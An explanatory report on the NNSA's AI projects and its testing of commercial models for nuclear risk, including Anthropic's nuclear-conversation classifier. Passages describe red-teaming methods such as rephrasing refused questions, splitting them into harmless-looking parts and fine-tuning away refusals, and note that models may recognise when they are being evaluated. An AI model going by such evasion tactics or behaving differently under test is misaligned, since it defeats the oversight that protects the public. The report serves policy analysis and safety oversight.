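The NNSA is adding two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will run both physics simulations and AI agents. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia are building them, and the agency expects them to be fully running in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

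### Amazon's classified cloud

On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data. The agency wants it to connect its scattered laboratories and plants, so that the people who design parts and those who make them can use the same tools. The NNSA will run its first Genesis projects there, along with engineering, simulation and data analysis. The agency has not said which AI models, if any, the cloud offers.

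The agency describes this as the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for such data. The qualification matters because Sandia had already put a Microsoft cloud for secret information on the national security network (Sandia Lab News, 2025). It isn't clear whether Microsoft's system could hold Restricted Data.

Amazon also has a contract with the NNSA for an "AWS Genesis Demonstrator". According to Defense Daily's *NNSA Explores Pilot Project With AWS For Genesis, Fed Spending Site Says*, the contract is worth between $10 million and $30.7 million, could run until January 2029, and is funded from the NNSA's weapons budget. The NNSA awarded it without competition. Whether the contract pays for the new cloud environment is not public.

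### Aires Tide

The NNSA's best-known AI project is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that it unveiled in June 2026. The cone carries no warhead, only instruments to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories and the NNSA's Kansas City plant built it to demonstrate a method, with no plan to put it into production.

Engineers used AI in the design to work out the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power supply, and to help it cope with heat and stress, according to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026). In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, said his team connected the AI to its existing simulation software. An engineer might ask for a structure that held the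 payload in a certain place without getting too hot, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. The team used what the magazine calls "OpenAI Version 3", probably o3, one of the o-series models.

The simulations were ordinary physics calculations, and El Capitan ran the ones for heat flow and vibration. The AI saved engineers from setting up each case by hand, which Turner says can take up nearly all their time.

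3D printing made construction fast. A single machine printed the body in a nickel alloy as seven nested pieces in under six days. Staff then separated and assembled the pieces.

In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one of them. The NNSA (2026) called both flights successful. The drops tested the sensors and showed that the vehicle could fall stably. But a balloon drop is much gentler than a warhead's return from space, and no flight of the full-size version has been reported.

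The NNSA says Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing". Sandia says it took five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. The NNSA has not published its calculation, but Sandia also says the vehicles were 15 times cheaper to produce, so much of the saving probably came from the printer. To measure AI's contribution, the laboratories would have to design a similar vehicle without AI and print that one too, which they have not reported doing.

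The NNSA also presents Aires Tide as the first demonstration of the Genesis platform, although the team started work in October 2025, the month before Trump signed the order. Turner said the hard part was getting people at different sites to share design files, a problem that a common platform might solve.

Williams draws a bigger conclusion from it. He wants the NNSA to be able to quickly develop new kinds of nuclear weapon beyond those already planned, and he sees AI design combined with 3D printing as a way to do it. His essay distinguishes between designing weapons, where he thinks AI can help, and using them, which only the president can decide. The distinction is reasonable but leaves open how engineers should check an AI-proposed design for a weapon they cannot test by exploding it.

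### Williams on keeping up with industry

On the day the NNSA announced the Amazon cloud, Williams spoke at Amazon's conference in Washington. He said the NNSA had been a leading buyer of the world's most powerful computers for 30 years because it needed them to model nuclear explosions. It has lost that position with AI. According to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, he called government spending "a rounding error" compared with industry's. He said the government "can no longer set the pace" and that an agency that took five to seven years to buy something could not keep up.

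FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that he compares industry to the middle of a river, where the current is fastest. An agency that builds its own separate systems drifts towards the bank, and industry has moved on by the time it finishes. He therefore thinks agencies should rent cloud services, which companies keep up to date, and do the same with AI.

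The NNSA's projects mostly support Williams's argument. Even Chandler, which the laboratories trained themselves, starts from weights that Meta and Nvidia paid to develop. Aires Tide is a partial exception, because Turner's team found that its industry partners could not print the body at the size and speed the team needed. The government still leads in some areas, including the physics simulations and classified data that make a general model useful for weapons work, so Williams's argument is strongest for the general models themselves.

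## Testing commercial models for nuclear and radiological risk

Williams wants the NNSA to keep up with AI companies, but it also has to find out whether their products could help someone build a bomb. Companies take part in its tests voluntarily, and the public has learned almost nothing about the results.

### Bombs, theft and sabotage

Public documents describe the dangers only in general terms. The most familiar danger is that a model could help someone design or build a nuclear device. A radiological device is much simpler, so an attacker's main problem is obtaining the radioactive material.

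The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, has published more about the risks to nuclear sites. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation for experts in AI and nuclear security. According to its *Research Update* (2026), the nuclear experts kept naming two outcomes as the worst: theft of enough nuclear material for a device, and sabotage of a facility that releases a great deal of radiation.

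They worried mostly about theft of what an international convention calls Category I material. The category starts at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Operators guard such material with several independent barriers, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. They also keep building layouts and transport schedules secret, which makes an attack harder to plan.

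AI might weaken that secrecy. The workshop experts thought an attacker could use a model to gather scattered public information about a site and draw conclusions from it, to compare plans of attack, or to write convincing fake messages to employees. Civilian operators have long been open about safety, which was less risky when someone had to request the documents and piece them together by hand. The Forum calls these concerns preliminary. None of the abilities is specific to nuclear sites, so a model that could help plan a raid on a plutonium store could presumably also help plan one on a chemical plant.

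### Why the testers need Restricted Data

To judge a model's advice on weapon design, a tester needs to know the correct answer, which is often Restricted Data. The tester also needs to know where real weapons programmes get stuck, which is known partly from intelligence on other countries and terrorist groups.

A company without knowledge of weapons design can misjudge a model's answers in two ways. Its staff may mistake a wrong answer for a dangerous one because it looks technical, which wastes some effort. They may also overlook a short remark that a weapons designer would recognise as the missing piece of a design. The second error is much worse, and nobody at the company would know it had happened.

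OpenAI tested its reasoning model o1 for nuclear and radiological risk without using any classified information or Restricted Data. In the model's 2024 system card, the safety report published with it, OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that it could not assess certain steps in the process and that a comprehensive evaluation would need DOE's help.

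The test questions are sensitive too. Good testers concentrate on the steps that hold back a weapons programme, so a list of their questions would reveal those steps. Even marking one of the model's answers correct would confirm weapons information to anyone who saw the mark. The NNSA therefore can't send its questions to a company and ask for the answers. Its testers need access to the model in a place where they can type classified questions and keep classified records.

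The Forum's workshops avoided this difficulty by leaving out weapon design and covering the security of sites and materials, which experts can discuss more openly. That is sensible for an industry body, but it leaves only the government able to test properly whether models can help with weapon design.

### What Biden asked for in October 2024

In his national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, President Biden put the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in charge of voluntary unclassified tests of AI models for most dangers and gave DOE the lead on nuclear risk. The memorandum gave DOE, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk.

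Biden wanted facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests. He also wanted automated evaluations, in which a program asks each model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. These are easy to repeat whenever a company releases a new model, and they allow fair comparisons, but they only cover what their writers thought of. So he asked for an interface for human red-teamers too, who can follow up on a partial answer, rephrase a question that the model refused, or split it into parts that look harmless.

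Finally, he told the agency to work out technical and legal ways to move models into these facilities quickly and securely. The instruction covered companies' proprietary models, open-weight models and the government's own, so the NNSA would have been able to run the same tests on DOE's models as on Anthropic's.

| Due | Task for DOE |
|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the testing capability |
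| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Complete the first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | Draw up a plan, with other agencies, for classified tests of chemical and biological risk |
| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
| July 21, 2025, then at least yearly | Report to the president on the nuclear evaluations |

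The evaluations had to include tests of the model as it was and, where appropriate, tests after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of material. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and if a model refuses every question, the tester learns that the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them. Someone who stole the weights, or downloaded an open-weight model, could use fine-tuning to remove the refusals. Tests on a modified model give a better idea of the worst case, which is the case to plan for with an open-weight model.

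In the yearly report, DOE had to summarise its findings, assess whether its testing methods were good enough, and recommend any corrective action, including any steps needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. Biden's staff apparently foresaw that the testers might find a commercial model that could produce weapons secrets, and that someone would then have to decide how to protect it.

All the deadlines fell after Trump took office. He left the memorandum in place for more than 16 months, so the NNSA had time to carry out the tasks under both presidents. But the reports went to the White House, and DOE was not required to publish them.

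### What replaced the memorandum

In June 2026, Trump replaced the October 2024 memorandum with NSPM-11 and rescinded the guidance associated with the earlier memorandum. The text the White House published does not assign the NNSA any testing, though a classified annex due by September 3 may have restored that task.

The closest public provision instructs the Secretary of Energy and three other officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. These are meant to protect the companies' technology from theft and copying. Trying to steal a model's weights is a different exercise from asking the model about warheads. Trump also ordered the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to develop standard methods for testing AI in national security, with no role for DOE.

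The NNSA can probably keep testing models without a presidential instruction. Trump stated that NSPM-11 does not impair any authority that agencies have by law, and the NNSA's legal mission already includes stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so it doesn't obviously need anything more than a company's agreement to hand over its model. Nothing published still requires the agency to finish a first evaluation within 30 days or to report to the president every year, though the annex might.

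The Department of Energy still claims on its website to lead this testing. That is weak evidence of a current order, because the wording closely follows a sentence in its press release about Biden's memorandum, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

NSPM-11 could also affect which companies' models the NNSA can test. Trump told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the government depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include testing, so the NNSA could probably keep testing a company's models after the government had stopped buying them.

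The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress, would establish in law a seven-year testing programme using the national laboratories. Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California introduced it in July 2026, according to *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a report by the local radio station KDXU. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years would have to give testers secure access to their models and the technical information needed for testing. The testers would also look for deceptive behaviour and ways round a model's guardrails. DOE would report to Congress within a year and annually after that.

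The bill would end the voluntary system only for the largest developers. Arcee, which is building Genesis-Science-1 for DOE, would almost certainly fall below the threshold, although anyone will be able to download and fine-tune its model.

### One test from start to finish

Anthropic's arrangement with the NNSA is the best documented. It began six months before the memorandum, so Biden was partly ordering the agency to expand testing it already did on a small scale.

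Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, so that testers could get access to it. The top secret environment has to keep the NNSA's questions from leaking and Anthropic's model weights under the company's control.

NNSA staff then red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was to run until February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been publicly available since June 2024, so its tests came after its release. Biden's 30-day limit would not have prevented this, because the 30 days began when the NNSA received the model, and a company could hand over a model months after releasing it.

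Anthropic did not publish the findings when it announced the pilot in November 2024, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic wrote that the agency had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it. The company used the list to build a classifier that flags suspicious conversations. The list doesn't show whether Claude had ever given a dangerous answer, because weapons experts could have written it even if the model they tested was no use to a bomb-maker.

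In a short public account in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the NNSA had assessed its models for proliferation risk and that the two were still working together on evaluations. It did not say what the NNSA had concluded, which versions were tested, or whether any model had been changed as a result. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim of the partnership differently, as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Both may be true, but assessing whether a model is dangerous is different from assessing whether the government should use it.

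DOE may be able to do something similar with OpenAI, which had said that a full evaluation of o1 would need the department. Weapons scientists use OpenAI's models on Venado, so they already have much of the access an evaluation requires. However, the laboratories can run OpenAI's model with guardrails adapted to weapons work, and testing that version would show more about what the model knows than about what a member of the public could get from it.

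### Whether anyone outside can check

The objection to this system is that outsiders have to take the result on trust. A company can advertise that its model was tested without saying how it did, and the NNSA can't easily correct a misleading impression without revealing what it found.

Even an honest report that testers found nothing is hard to interpret. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It also referred to evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Those tests had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the caution applies to the NNSA's work as well. A long series of questions about plutonium, on an isolated computer, would be a fairly strong sign to a model that it is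 being tested.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A public ranking of models by how well they answer questions about weapons would help a bomb-maker choose which one to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, publications on AI and nuclear threats can create hazards by spreading information or drawing attention to it, so the Forum releases its material only after experts have reviewed it.

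Defenders of the system can also say that people with security clearances check the work on everyone else's behalf. This was partly true under Biden's memorandum. Agencies had to share test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed, and the president received an assessment of the testing methods. But DOE assessed its own methods, and the duty to provide that assessment has lapsed. The ATOMIC Act would give Congress a regular report, which seems a better check because Congress doesn't run the tests.

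The NNSA could also publish a good deal about its tests without helping anyone build a weapon. It could name the versions it tested and say whether it tested them before release, how many hours its staff spent, whether they used fine-tuning, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. None of this would reveal the test questions or answers. Outsiders could then tell a serious test from a token one, though they still couldn't confirm the verdict. There is much less reason to keep these facts secret than to keep the findings secret.

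The Forum hopes to design evaluations that use no sensitive or classified information, which would in principle let other researchers repeat them. These evaluations would suit questions about the security of nuclear sites better than questions about weapon design.

### Whether a model adds anything to an old science

Some doubt that the risk is large enough to matter, however well the NNSA tests for it. Physicists worked out how to build a nuclear weapon in the 1940s. The Forum's *Research Update* concluded that a malicious person's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. Biology and cybersecurity, it noted, lack the same physical barriers. On this view, the effort would be better spent on testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites.

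A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a terrorist group has a chance m of getting enough material and, once it has the material, a chance k of turning it into a working bomb. Its overall chance of success is

P = m × k

If m is 1 in 1,000 and k is 1 in 5, figures chosen only for illustration, P is 1 in 5,000. If advice from an AI model doubles k to 2 in 5, P doubles to 1 in 2,500. The difficulty of getting material keeps P low, but it doesn't cancel the effect of the advice.

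The sceptics' best answer is that k may already be high, because a group competent enough to steal plutonium may also be competent enough to use it, or to recruit someone who is. If k is 0.9, even a perfect adviser could raise P by only a ninth. So the disagreement depends partly on how much a group that had the material would still need to learn. Weapons designers can judge that much better than AI companies can, which is another reason to have them do the testing.

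The answer also depends on who the adversary is. The argument about access to material does not apply to a government that already has enriched uranium. Such a government presumably has trained physicists too, and a model might save it time without enabling it to do anything new. Saving it a year of work could still matter a lot to its neighbours.

AI may also affect m. All the abilities that worried the workshop experts, such as piecing together the layout of a site or deceiving its staff, would make material easier to steal. If access to material is the main obstacle, help with getting it is the most dangerous kind, and testers who asked only about weapon design would miss it. The published accounts of the Claude tests don't give the amount of time the NNSA spent on theft and sabotage.

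OpenAI's reassuring assessment of o1 dates from 2024, and developers have released far more capable models since. A finding that one model gives no real help is weak evidence about its successors, so the NNSA would have to keep testing even if the sceptics are right today. The tests cost little relative to the size of the danger, and continuing them seems worthwhile even if they are unlikely to find anything. The sceptics have a stronger point about priorities, because securing plutonium stores matters more than testing chatbots.

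### Testing AI for the power grid

DOE also tests whether attackers can turn an AI model against the utility that uses it. Its cybersecurity office for the energy sector runs AI-FORTS, a research programme that began in 2024 and pays for test facilities at two of the weapons laboratories.

Lawrence Livermore and the cybersecurity office unveiled the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. Utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and researchers can upload a model and attack it. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the platform measures how likely a model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, expose sensitive data, or perform worse when something around it fails. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that every model goes through comparable tests, so users can see which is the most robust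 and by how much. Because users must upload the model, the testbed presumably excludes frontier models whose weights only the developer holds, unless the developer takes part.

In Sandia's STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems) project, researchers emulate the computers and physical equipment of an energy facility and observe how an AI system performs under realistic conditions and possible cyberattacks. A model that does well on test questions may still do something harmful when it controls a real valve or switch, and emulation lets researchers discover this safely.

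These tests are much more open than the NNSA's, because the utility that uploads a model to Mjölnir sees the results and can act on them. But the same institution can still build a tool and test it. ExecutiveGov reported that Sandia is also using money from the same programme to develop C2E2, an AI tool that detects attacks on energy systems. DOE claims that C2E2 finds and locates threats with 95 per cent accuracy. STAISYS would be an obvious place to check that figure, but Sandia would then be testing its own tool.

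## The nuclear-conversation classifier, a safeguard built with the testers

The NNSA also helped make and check a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. The program labels conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects as concerning or benign, and it does not change Claude or what Claude knows. The NNSA, which had spent a year red-teaming Claude, told Anthropic what a concerning conversation looks like, and NNSA staff then reviewed the test results.

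### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

Anthropic wanted to stop people getting help with nuclear weapons without bothering students, doctors and reactor engineers who ask about the same physics. This required both the NNSA's knowledge of weapons, which is largely classified, and users' conversations, which Anthropic did not want to give to a government agency.

Anthropic's staff were allowed to read the NNSA's list of warning signs and built the classifier from it. To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these synthetic prompts, each with an expected label. Presumably, a question about how hospitals store radioactive sources would be labeled benign, and a request for help with the dimensions of a weapon part would be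 labeled concerning.

Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to their comments and repeated the cycle.

If a conversation is worrying for a reason that is itself Restricted Data, that reason can't be on a list that Anthropic's staff are allowed to read. The classifier would catch such a conversation only if it also showed one of the signs that the NNSA could share, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much the list leaves out.

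### What the test scores show

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Overall it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, which Anthropic's announcement rounded to 96 per cent.

Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but its three percentages give a good estimate. All the errors were missed concerning prompts. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

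0.052 × c = 0.038

so c is about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the 220.

With so few prompts, the true detection rate for prompts of this kind could be anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent. Anthropic does not say whether the published scores came from new prompts or from ones its staff had already used to improve the classifier. Reused prompts would inflate the scores.

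Axios at first described the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations that the tool had labelled harmful, and later corrected its story. The type of error matters because a missed conversation could leave someone working on a weapon unnoticed, while a false alarm is usually just a nuisance, though there may be an enormous number of them.

### What accuracy means across millions of conversations

Hardly any of Claude's users are trying to build a bomb, so even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Let p be the share of conversations that are concerning, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of benign conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

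p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning and f is 0.1 per cent. Both figures are illustrative, since Anthropic has published neither. Of 10 million conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier, with a detection rate of 95 per cent, would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 benign ones, so about 1 flag in 106 would be correct.

Overall accuracy is almost meaningless here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 per cent of the time on the same conversations.

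The result depends heavily on f, and the test could not measure f well. If f were 1 per cent, a classifier would still make no mistakes on 80 benign prompts about 45 per cent of the time. The chance of no errors in n benign prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent, the usual cut-off in statistics, gives an upper bound on f of about 3/n. For 80 prompts, the bound is about 3.7 per cent.

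| False-positive rate (f) | False alarms in 10 million conversations | Share of flags that are correct | Benign prompts, with no errors, needed to show f is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 370,000 | 1 in 3,900 | about 80 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

The top row is too pessimistic, though. Anthropic's benign prompts were presumably about nuclear energy, medicine and policy, the subjects most likely to confuse the classifier. Most real conversations are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, where it should almost never make a mistake. If 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on a nuclear subject, and the classifier wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of the benign ones among those and no conversations on other subjects, it would raise about 370 false alarms in 10 million conversations,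 and about 1 flag in 5 would be correct.

Even the 1 in 5 figure would be bad if Anthropic closed the account of everyone the classifier flagged, but a high rate of false alarms is tolerable if a flag only sends the conversation to a more careful check. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this second design for a different set of filters, which stop users from tricking Claude into harmful answers. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one checks only those it flags.

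In the example with 10,000 false alarms, a second check that cleared 99 per cent of them and kept 95 per cent of the real cases would leave about 100 false alarms and 90 real cases, few enough for a person to read. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because they may well misclassify the same conversations.

### After the launch

Anthropic began with what it called an experimental deployment on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. Partial coverage limits the detection rate in practice. If the classifier ran on a tenth of all conversations, it would catch fewer than a tenth of the concerning ones, however well it had scored in the test.

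The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but it did on the first real conversations. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Another existing Anthropic tool summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. So the two-stage approach worked in at least this case, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the mistake.

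Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier works is that it caught the company's own red-teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. That is better evidence than a staged demonstration. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts the classifier missed, and a prompt written to alarm is probably easier to spot than one written to look like homework.

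Anthropic does not seem to have published any new scores for the classifier since then, and its later reports give only indirect hints about nuclear risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has headings for chemical, biological and cyber evaluations but none for nuclear ones. This is weak evidence that the company changed its practice, since it could test for nuclear risk without giving it a heading.

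In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to misuse its models. The summary of PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, but no nuclear cases. Nuclear cases may be very rare, or Anthropic and the government may not want to discuss them.

Politics has also put the partnership in doubt. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The review affected more than the classifier, because staff across Lawrence Livermore could use Claude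 (Axios, 2026, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*).

The outcome of that review does not appear to be public. Anthropic is now one of the companies contributing to Genesis, so DOE has not cut it off completely. If the NNSA stopped helping, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, but it would have no one with the right knowledge to update the warning signs as models and users changed.

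### Whether other companies have adopted it

Anthropic offered the partnership as a "blueprint" for other developers and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

As far as is known, no other company has publicly said that it uses the classifier or has built its own with the NNSA. One may have done either without announcing it, since companies don't always describe their misuse filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the update that came out of its workshops with nuclear experts, mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work. It also mentions removing dangerous information from models and limiting how much sensitive information is public. The Forum does not recommend one over the others, and it says there is substantial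 uncertainty about which industry should act.

In the nearest equivalent at another company, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, access to unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse.

Anthropic's approach would be hard to apply to open-weight models such as Genesis-Science-1. A classifier could protect a version hosted by Arcee or a laboratory, but not the copies other people run on their own machines.

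### Testers who help design what they test

The NNSA supplied the warning signs and example prompts, and confirmed that the classifier had labelled the test prompts correctly. Its approval therefore shows that Anthropic applied the agency's criteria faithfully, but not that the criteria were right. If the NNSA's staff had left out a route to a weapon, their examples would probably have omitted it too, and the classifier could have scored perfectly on the test while missing everyone who took that route.

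There is still a good case for the arrangement. Anthropic's staff lack the weapons knowledge to write the list themselves, and the NNSA's staff had presumably learned from their red-teaming where Claude was weak. Letting the NNSA's staff report those weaknesses but not help fix them would be wasteful.

Other government testers also help improve the safeguards they examine. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the company gave both bodies prototypes of its safeguards to test for weaknesses before launch. It also gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. OpenAI let the British testers switch off individual protections and read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

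The main difference from the published account of the nuclear classifier is that those testers were trying to break the safeguard. Anthropic describes NNSA staff checking labels, but not disguising a weapons question to see if it would get through, though the staff may have done so in the classified environment. An attack is a much better test, because the attacker is not limited to cases the designers thought of.

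The NNSA also has some stake in the result, because if it later found that the classifier missed an important kind of conversation, it would be reporting a failure of its own advice. This conflict is milder than if the NNSA sold the product, and weapons scientists have strong reasons to want the classifier to work. A shared blind spot seems a more serious risk than deliberate leniency, since honest people can have blind spots too. That risk would grow if other companies adopted the same list, because any gap in it would then be in all of their filters.

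Nobody outside the partnership has published a check of the classifier, and the public scores all come from Anthropic. Some checks would need no security clearance. Physics teachers, historians and nuclear engineers could write thousands of harmless questions, and Anthropic could report how many the classifier flagged. That would measure f far better than 80 prompts can. The company could also publish how many real conversations the classifier flags in a month and what share Anthropic still considers concerning after a second look.

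Testing the detection rate is harder because someone has to write convincing dangerous questions without having seen the NNSA's list, and know enough about weapons to be sure the questions are dangerous. Most Americans with that knowledge work for the NNSA or its laboratories, so even a separate team would probably have to come from inside the department.

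## Where the builder and the tester overlap

DOE's roles as builder and tester overlap in the NNSA itself, the companies it deals with, the laboratories' staff, and the chain of command. Nobody has publicly documented a test result that any of these overlaps distorted. But the results are secret, so outsiders could not tell a softened finding from an honest one. At best, they can work out where pressure to soften findings would come from.

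### An agency with its own models

Brandon Williams runs the agency that red-teams commercial models, and he also builds AI. At Amazon's conference in June 2026, he said that while Gil worked on bringing industry into Genesis, his own job was "to run the dark side of that", FedScoop reported.

One risk is that the three weapons laboratories could use their test records as training data for Chandler, the model they trained together. To test a company's model, weapons scientists ask it hard questions about weapon design and judge the answers. A transcript of those answers, with an expert's corrections, would be close to ideal training data. The transcript would be classified, so the company probably wouldn't find out. The NNSA doesn't sell Chandler, which limits the commercial harm. But companies hand over their models voluntarily, and one that suspected this was happening might stop.

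Builders and testers also judge the same result differently. A model that answered every question about warheads correctly would be an excellent assistant for Los Alamos but unfit for public release. Scientists who have spent a year working with a model whose guardrails the laboratory has loosened may come to see such answers as unremarkable, or they may be stricter than other testers because they know how much the model can do. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

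The most awkward case is probably Genesis-Science-1, the department's own public model. It will have open weights, whereas Chandler runs on classified computers, where a dangerous answer reaches only people with clearances. DOE's scientists also supply some of Genesis-Science-1's data and design its tests. If NNSA staff tested it before release and found that it helped with a step in making plutonium, they would be asking the Secretary to delay one of his own projects. The department loses little by being strict with a company's model, and the company could object if it thought the NNSA had judged the model too harshly. With Genesis-Science-1, nearly everyone who knew the result would be working for DOE or with it.

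There is no public sign that the NNSA has tested Genesis-Science-1, or that anyone has used test records to train Chandler.

### Companies on both sides

On December 18, 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations that wanted to work on Genesis, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, four of the leading American developers of frontier models (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The department was also asking industry for ideas on AI for national security, with replies due in January.

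The table covers the companies that develop models DOE uses or might test, plus Amazon, which helped Anthropic prepare Claude for NNSA testing.

| Company | Supplier | Partner | Tested for nuclear risk by the NNSA, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude for coding and drafting; donations to the Genesis consortium | Signed in December 2025 | Yes, from April 2024 |
| OpenAI | Reasoning models on Venado, the classified Los Alamos supercomputer; $200 million in donations | Signed in December 2025 | No, though Los Alamos worked with the company on assessing its models |
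| Google | Gemini for department staff; donations | Signed in December 2025 | No |
| xAI | Nothing in the department's staff tools | Signed in December 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | Helped bring OpenAI's models to Venado; a cloud for secret data at Sandia | Signed in December 2025 | No |
| Nvidia | Processors; one of Chandler's starting models; $1 billion in donations | Signed in December 2025 | No |
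| Amazon Web Services | The NNSA's classified cloud | Signed in December 2025 | No |
| Meta | Open-weight starting models for Chandler | Not among the 24 | No |
| Arcee AI | Genesis-Science-1 | Works with DOE through its open models initiative | No |

Anthropic is the only company with a "yes" in the last column. The column probably understates the testing, because the NNSA publishes no list of its tests and DOE claims to lead the government's work on frontier models generally. If the NNSA has secretly tested OpenAI's or Google's models, those companies have the same three roles as Anthropic.

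A signature on a memorandum is weak evidence of dependence. DOE says the signers had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the laboratories, and Oracle's agreement is non-binding, according to Jamison. Anthropic's agreement goes further, establishing a multi-year partnership on energy, biology and research productivity in which the company provides tools and technical experts to help scientists connect Claude to their data and instruments. OpenAI wanted a similar partnership, and its vice president for science, Kevin Weil, met department officials on the day of the announcement to discuss deepening its work with the laboratories, FedScoop reported.

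The donations are a bigger concern. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) put the consortium's commitments at more than $800 million. By November they had reached $2.5 billion, over five times the $467.8 million that the Senate's draft would allow for Genesis. Little of the $2.5 billion is cash, so the comparison overstates the donors' contribution, but Gil still could not replace it from his budget if the companies withdrew. Even without bribery, this dependence could affect a test if a senior official felt it was a bad time to tell a donor its model was dangerous.

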